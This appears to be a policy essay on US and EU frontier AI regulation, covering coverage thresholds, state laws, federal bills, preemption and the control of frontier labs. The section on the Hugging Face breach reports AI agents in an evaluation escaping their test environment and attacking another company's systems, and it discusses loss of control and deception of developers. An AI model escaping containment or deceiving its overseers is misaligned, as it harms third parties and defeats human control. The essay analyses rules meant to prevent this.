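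Caputo doesn't claim that this will happen. Reasoning models and artificial training data also take a lot of computation, so the richest companies might still keep their lead. Training runs have kept growing so far, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027. But such counts don't show how much of the computation went into pretraining, or how well the total still predicts ability. A law that counts reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, can follow part of the shift, but it can't follow the shift to inference if it counts only training.

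He suggests requiring more openness from likely leaders, looking for new bottlenecks, and hiring more experts into government. One possible bottleneck is sensitive data. Under this approach, a model trained on certain biological research would need closer checks whatever its size. He warns that creating bottlenecks artificially could make the industry more concentrated, and that a government able to monitor AI in detail could abuse that power.

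The crowded frontier he describes would be just as much of a problem for anyone who wants to measure companies instead of models, because many frontier developers would then be small.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead to regulate any company that does frontier research on a large scale. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means developing models on broad data with the express or foreseeable aim that they can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human or better. The $1 billion is only an example, and they note that a legislature could choose another sum or count only spending on computing.

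They also prefer to regulate companies because some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one can act on its own and the other can explain how to make a pathogen. A law whose duties concern individual models could miss all of these dangers.

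Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. AI developers resemble banks in this comparison because they keep changing their models and the software around them. A rule that applies to each new model has to define what makes a model new, which is hard for a developer that updates its chatbot every week. A law that regulates the company can require it to report at set intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, wherever it found them.

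The comparison with banks is more persuasive as an argument about duties than as an argument for this particular trigger. A spending test has its own accounting problems, since a company may use the same chips for research at night and for customers during the day. What a company "plans" to spend depends on internal documents. By the standards of Bommasani and colleagues, the number is available early but hard for outsiders to check, especially if the company is private.

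### Whom would a spending test miss?

Rules based on company size could miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size for this reason, and give DeepSeek as their example. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and staff. Bommasani and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic are also fairly small by ordinary measures such as number of employees. A test based on AI spending would not class those two as small, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear, but it could still miss a firm that reaches the frontier cheaply.

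Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for large developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

A large company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Their answer to this is convincing. Courts and regulators already disregard such divisions in banking and labour law, and so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. SB 53 adds together the revenues of companies under common control. That does not address a real spin-off, in which researchers leave, find their own investors and take their knowledge with them, because the new company may have no parent whose spending or revenue the law could count.

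Every test is hard to apply to foreign developers. Crowell & Moring point out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based. But a state attorney general may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in America or to check its accounts, and computation in a foreign data centre is hardly easier to verify.

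Someone who modifies an open-weight model can also gain most of its abilities for a small fraction of the original cost. SB 1047 would have required at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training before the modified version counted as a separate model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model only by using more than a third of the original training computation, according to Technology's Legal Edge. These thresholds exempt thousands of harmless projects, but removing a model's refusals of dangerous requests takes far less computation than either threshold.

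A company can also be large and do nothing dangerous. The sample definition would exclude a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software, because driving is a single task, but it would cover a phone manufacturer that spends $1.2 billion on a mediocre general assistant. Being covered would cost the manufacturer little if the law only required a yearly report, and a lot more if it required a licence.

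### Three models under three tests

Suppose a large laboratory earns $10 billion a year and spends $5 billion on general AI research. Its biggest model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its small reasoning model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. A start-up with $5 million in revenue and $20 million in spending downloads the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and uses another 10^24 FLOP to train it on virology research.

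| Model | Compute test: over 10^26 FLOP | Compute-and-revenue test: over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Spending test: over $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory's biggest model (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Same laboratory's small reasoning model (6 × 10^24 FLOP) | Missed | Missed, although the company is covered because of its biggest model | Covered, if the duties extend to all the company's models |
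| Start-up's modified open-weight model (1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, of which the start-up used 10^24) | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The European threshold of 10^25 would not change these results much. It would cover the original open-weight model and its developer. The start-up's training used well below a third of the original model's compute, so it probably wouldn't become a provider with duties of its own.

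Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal does best on the small reasoning model. Their test covers the model because it already covers the company, so no one has to decide how to count the model's training. But all three tests miss the start-up's model, which may be the most worrying model of the three.

### The combined laws of 2026

The American state laws now set thresholds for both the model and the company. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. A small company that trains a very large model still has some obligations, such as publishing basic information and reporting serious incidents.

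Legislators added the revenue condition to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis. They first set it at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million in response to objections, according to the Assembly committee's final analysis. They also removed a provision that would have covered some models below the compute threshold.

As first signed, New York's RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some cheaper models that developers made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. In 2026, legislators replaced the spending condition with California's revenue condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE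 Act to Align More Closely*. Illinois then passed a law with definitions that Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "materially identical" to California's and New York's.

Combining the two tests fixes some of the faults of each. A supermarket chain with high revenue has no duties until it trains a frontier model, and a university that trains one avoids the heavier duties unless its revenue is also above the threshold. As computing gets cheaper and more companies pass 10^26 FLOP, the revenue condition will keep the heaviest duties on the richest of them. The three states have also avoided much of the patchwork, because a developer can work out its status once for all three. Some of the duties already concern the company more than the model. For example, large developers have to describe how they protect unreleased weights and manage risks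 from using their own models internally.

Revenue is an odd measure, though, because it depends on what a company sells rather than what it builds. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion that September without having a product. A company like that could train a frontier model with investors' money and still not count as large. New York's original spending test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's could both have covered it. New York's switch to revenue made its law more consistent with California's, but spending was the better measure.

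The small reasoning model also remains outside most of the rules. California's main duties concern frontier models, so developers of any size are encouraged, but not required, to report a serious incident with a model below the frontier threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard combined triggers as a sensible intermediate step. The natural next step would be to extend the largest developers' duties to every general-purpose model they build. Regulators could then use computation as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, as a simple first filter to identify which companies deserve a closer look.

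Start-ups that modify other people's models are probably still exempt. California counts the original training run towards a modified model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that retrains a model does more than that, but it would rarely use 10^26 FLOP.

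California's legislators knew about the gap and wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, as a California Legislature analysis explains, and the changes take effect only if the legislature passes them.

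Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are most confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against attackers who use AI, a measure that doesn't require the government to identify the model's developer.

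## How strict should the rules for frontier developers be?

In late 2026, the law mostly requires frontier developers to publish documents and report accidents. Bills before the US Congress would go further by requiring outside inspections, setting minimum standards or letting an official shut a model down. Members of the House of Representatives introduced two of these bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

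### Promises and publication

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence imposes no legal duties. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator, and report the results to an independent board committee. The accord does not set a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could run different tests and both claim to have complied. Developers' participation is also voluntary under a June executive order, which lets the federal government examine an advanced model's national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026).

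Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risks, which results would make them act, and how they protect their model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027, but will give developers 72 hours to report most incidents.

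SB 53 is stricter than a pure disclosure law in one respect, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises to withhold any model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen must therefore keep that promise or publicly withdraw it. The law may reward vaguer promises, such as a promise only to "consider" such a finding, because they are almost impossible to break.

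### Audits

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). An audit can check whether a developer follows its framework or whether the framework is good enough. Only the second check helps much when a developer has promised too little.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set stricter requirements for larger developers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. For the largest developers (roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*), a private organisation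 licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. These verifiers could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months.

A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a demanding test because nobody has good estimates of the probabilities. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, but couldn't itself stop the model.

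The developer would choose and pay its verifier, a familiar weakness of auditing. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company, and in 2002 Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to prove their independence and lets the government revoke their licences. But it also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where someone proves that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that verifiers shouldn't have such protection when public safety depends on their work. ARI is right, because a verifier that can't be held liable for negligence has less reason to be strict with the developer paying it.

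### Certification by choice

In 2025, before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse of a model. If a body carelessly overlooked violations, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

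California's SB 813 would have introduced a version of this by making certification a defence in some cases of injury or property damage. It stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025. Virginia has since passed a law that only requires officials to study whether such verifiers are feasible, according to DLA Piper.

Private bodies could probably update their standards faster than a legislature, and could pay specialists more than a government can. But the incentive to join is protection from lawsuits, so a developer that expects to win most cases has little reason to do so. One that does join can look for the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act keeps the licensed private inspectors but makes inspection compulsory for the largest developers.

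### Minimum standards and a duty of care

ARI would have the government write the standards and do the inspecting. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to meet federal standards on five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
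- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control

Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies continuously, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could take over some of this work later, but only the government could decide whether a framework was adequate. The regulator would review the standards periodically and could never lower the margin of safety, although it could drop a technical requirement that better methods had made unnecessary. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

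*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more general rule that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Their bill would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

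A duty of care requires developers to take reasonable precautions but doesn't list them. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose a test costs $10 million and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. On average the test would prevent $50 million in harm, so a developer that skipped it was probably careless. The duty can cover new dangers without new legislation, but developers may learn what it required only after someone has been hurt and a court has ruled.

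### Orders to stop

Three of the proposals would let officials halt a model in an emergency, with very different limits.

Under ARI's blueprint, an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in effect while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

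Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the Secretary could renew with a new finding. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making a close copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). This limit would matter because, according to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified.

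The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, requires developers to be able to stop a model from running and cut off users' access to it. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets officials act earlier. The order would have no expiry date, and an appeal to the department wouldn't suspend it, so a developer would have fewer ways to get it lifted than under the FRONTIER Act.

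### Licences and bans

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, became the best-known academic treatment of the idea. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and that such abilities spread quickly. They proposed developing safety standards, requiring developers to register and report, and enforcing the standards, possibly through licences to release or even train a model. They also warned that regulation could slow useful work and that companies could capture the regulator.

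Neither the United States nor the European Union has adopted such a licence. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar requirement, since a large developer couldn't build or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of who owns it and whom to contact. But officials would have no general power to refuse the filing. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further than licensing and proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

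### Europe's duties and the size of the penalties

The EU AI Act goes further than any American law in force. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can run its own tests and order a provider to restrict or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. Under the code, developers propose how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can disagree.

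| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Main demands | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord: signed September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, outside evaluation, board oversight | Evaluators that the companies hire | None |
| California SB 53: in force | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation |
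| New York RAISE Act: starts January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | A state office | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted 2026 | As in California | Much as in California, plus audits | Outside auditors | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act: in House committees, under revision | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | Reports; then frameworks and audits; then licensed verifiers | Auditors, verifiers, Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
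| Ball's proposal and SB 813: not adopted | Developers that join | Meet a private body's standards | Licensed private bodies | Loss of legal protection |
| ARI blueprint: not a bill | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in yearly training costs | Meet federal minimum standards | Government examiners | Left to Congress |
| Senate draft: under negotiation in September | Developers of the most capable models | Take care to prevent catastrophes; obey a block on release | Disputed | Not published |
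| AI Kill Switch Act: in a House committee | Companies that offer models costing over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million from them | Keep the ability to shut down; obey orders | Homeland Security | $2 million per day; $20 million for defying an order |
| EU AI Act: duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest above 10^25 FLOP | Document; for systemic risk, also test, reduce risks and report | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
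| Licensing: academic proposal of 2023 | Frontier developers | Get approval before training or release | A licensing authority | Loss of the licence |

The fines differ even more than the duties. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be about $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million. Defying an order under the Kill Switch Act would cost the company more than a third of each day's revenue. A developer that could gain months on its competitors by breaking the law might treat California's fine as a business expense, though it would also have to consider the publicity.

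### Which rules would have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation that prompted its models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines. They used several models, including at least one that OpenAI hadn't released and, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July.

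A law that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered the incident. Officials could not have used the Senate negotiators' power to block releases, because there was no release to block, although a duty of care might have applied to how OpenAI set up the test. A licence would have helped only if OpenAI had needed one to train or test the model. The European duties mainly concern models on the market, so they are poorly suited to an unreleased model, and the Commission couldn't yet issue fines in July.

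SB 53 was in force, and it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable without an injury, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the breach as a critical safety incident, unless the agents' conduct met the deception test in some other way. California could still have acted if OpenAI had broken its own framework.

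The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident. The bill covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured, and its exception for evaluations applies only to deception. The 72-hour deadline would have started when OpenAI had good reason to believe that its agents were responsible, so it wouldn't have helped OpenAI discover their role sooner. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet under the bill, developers report incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence, and the department only has to give Congress and the President an anonymised summary once a year, so the public might have learned less through the law than it did from Hugging Face.

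An emergency order would have been harder to justify, since the breach caused nowhere near 50 casualties or, as far as anyone has reported, $1 billion in damage. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something far worse.

The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill's text largely supports this reading, though it is open to argument. The bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to others and earns at least $500 million from it. If "such technology" means each particular system, the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model. It would more easily cover any model involved in the breach that OpenAI was already selling.

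The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. It covers a model pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to hack, and that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The department couldn't settle the matter by regulation, because the bill lets it revise which companies and systems are covered but not what counts as an incident.

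The timing explains the poor fit. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the text Lieu posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The sponsors later cited the breach as an example of the danger, but they introduced the bill with the exception for testing still in it. They could fix this by adding a sentence that covers any test affecting computers outside the developer's control.

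A shutdown order would have come after the break-in. The most useful rule would have been a standard for containing agents before anyone tests them for hacking skills. ARI's blueprint could produce one, because its standards cover cyberattacks and internal use, and its examiners would already be inspecting the company. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements might also include one, depending on how officials wrote them.

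### Should developers need permission?

Whether to rely on advance rules or on lawsuits afterwards is an old question in law. The economist Steven Shavell gave a standard answer in 1984. Lawsuits work well when companies understand the risks better than officials do, but badly when a company couldn't afford to pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue successfully. A company that expects to pay for its accidents will take sensible precautions. Frontier developers probably know more than officials, but they couldn't pay for the worst outcomes, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion in damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

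The argument for imposing strict duties on developers before harm occurs depends mainly on the risk of harm that money can't repair. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, according to AP. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, an institute that favours compulsory audits, says oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. Waiting could therefore make regulators' job harder.

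Developers' own promises are a weak substitute for law, because developers can rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the decision. This revision is understandable for a company facing competition, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others. A law that binds all of them would prevent this.

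People who prefer disclosure and liability doubt that officials know enough to demand more. The evidence about catastrophic risk is still disputed, and a regulator that chose the wrong safety test would force every developer to spend time on it. Governments are also short of people who can evaluate a frontier model. ARI itself concedes that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer as the field grows, and that there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If releases required a licence, a staff shortage would delay all of them, whereas under a disclosure law it would leave some reports unread.

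Delaying approval of a model also harms people, although they are harder to identify. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems, which remain exposed while the developer's application is pending. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they permitted but rarely for a benefit they postponed.

The two sides disagree about how much a licensing review would reduce the chance of a catastrophe and how large the loss would be. As an invented example, suppose a new model would bring its users $500 million in benefits each month, and a licence would delay it by three months, at a cost of $1.5 billion. If the review reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, it saves $2 billion on average and is worth the delay, but if the reduction is only 0.1 percentage points, it saves $1 billion and isn't.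 Nobody can currently measure the probability well enough to tell these two cases apart. People who think the catastrophe would be permanent will also put the loss far above $1 trillion, so almost any delay will seem worthwhile to them.

The strongest practical objection to licensing now is that a licence needs a standard. If experts can't agree on which test results make a model too dangerous, officials would approve or refuse applications largely at their discretion. That would be unfair to developers and easy for a president to abuse. It would be better to start by requiring disclosure and inspection now, including for models still being tested internally, and setting binding standards where the right precaution is already fairly clear, such as containing agents during hacking tests. A temporary emergency power with quick court review could deal with dangers the standards miss. This approach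 might still be too slow if a disaster is close, in which case licensing with imperfect criteria would be better than no licensing. It also doesn't answer the separate complaint that licences protect established companies from competitors.

### Federal law and the states

If Congress passes its own AI law, it has to decide what happens to the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens" and opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI in general (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). The White House has also opposed Republican state lawmakers. In February 2026,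 it called a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia of Utah "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating AI development. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave them free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over whether existing statutes would remain in force.

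In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. The concern is reasonable, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment before they needed a federal framework. If the bill overrode state laws immediately, developers might have fewer duties during that time than they have today.

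The technology industry argues for a single standard on the grounds that every additional state law costs money to follow. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small businesses. His association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is extra tax revenue, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. The cost argument is much weaker for the three frontier laws, because they have nearly identical definitions and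 cover very few companies, none of them small by ordinary standards.

Federal law could instead set a floor that states may exceed. Trahan proposed this on 19 November in a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. She hasn't released the text, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, for example, a court would have to decide whether that protects people more than a federal law that requires audits and reports within 72 hours. ARI's version would avoid some of this by comparing duties one at a time. A developer that met a federal duty would also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state duty on the same conduct, and the rest of the state law would still apply.

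Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Lieu will join the House leadership. AP found in early December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas a final law should include or whether it should preempt the states. Trump can also veto whatever they pass. If every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

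## Who controls the most capable systems today, and what is the danger in that?

Most of the duties in these laws and bills would fall on very few companies. In late 2026, five American developers train most of the world's most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

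Epoch AI compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. The table uses its data as of 1 September 2026. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a company seven points behind the leader is about six months behind.

| Company | Best model and score | Months behind the top score | Who can overrule the chief executive |
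|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 0 | A board whose majority the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Less than 1 | A board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1) | About 5 | Its founders, who hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (156.2) | About 5 | Nobody inside the company, because Elon Musk controls the votes |
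| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (155.2) | About 6 | Nobody inside the company, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied, since the gap between their scores was much smaller than the uncertainty in either. A June edition of Epoch AI's index had GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead. Google's best entry came from its Flash line of smaller, cheaper models, so it may understate what the company can build. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, just above Google's best entry.

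These scores are also weak evidence about models that developers use only internally. At least one unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and a company's best private model could be much more capable than any model outsiders can test.

### Chips, cloud and capital

The developers depend on a small group of suppliers and investors. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Each of the three also has a stake in a frontier developer. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and rent it computing power, although Google also competes with it. Google has its own data centres and designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on outsiders than other developers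 do.

Brookings cites a McKinsey estimate that companies could spend over $5 trillion on AI data centres by 2030. Even 1% of that is $50 billion, so a newcomer that wants to train frontier models will often need money or computing power from an established company.

A supplier could in principle stop a developer it thought was behaving dangerously, but a cloud provider that cut off Anthropic or OpenAI would lose one of its largest customers and damage its own investment. Suppliers are therefore probably a poor check on anything except a developer's failure to pay its bills.

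### Who can overrule the chief executives?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove every director of the company that develops OpenAI's models. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. These formal powers are considerable, but when OpenAI set up this structure in October 2025, mostly the same people sat on both boards.

In November 2023, an earlier version of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to replace him but couldn't run the company without its staff.

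Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the directors, who can dismiss Dario Amodei. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. As far as is publicly known, the Trust hasn't faced a confrontation like OpenAI's, so it is hard to say whether it would win one.

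Meta has no comparable body. Some of its shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg owns most of those. He owns about 13% of the company but casts about 61% of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him even if they all agree. Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. At Google, no one could outvote Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, and the two of them could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

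Altman and Amodei are therefore easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk, at least legally. Under all of these arrangements, directors and trustees learn most of what they know about a company's models from the people they are supposed to supervise, which weakens their oversight.

### How long does a lead last?

No company could do much with its lead if the most capable model belonged to a different company every few weeks. Epoch AI tracked which model topped its index from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen other models led between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the shorter leads as evidence of much fiercer competition.

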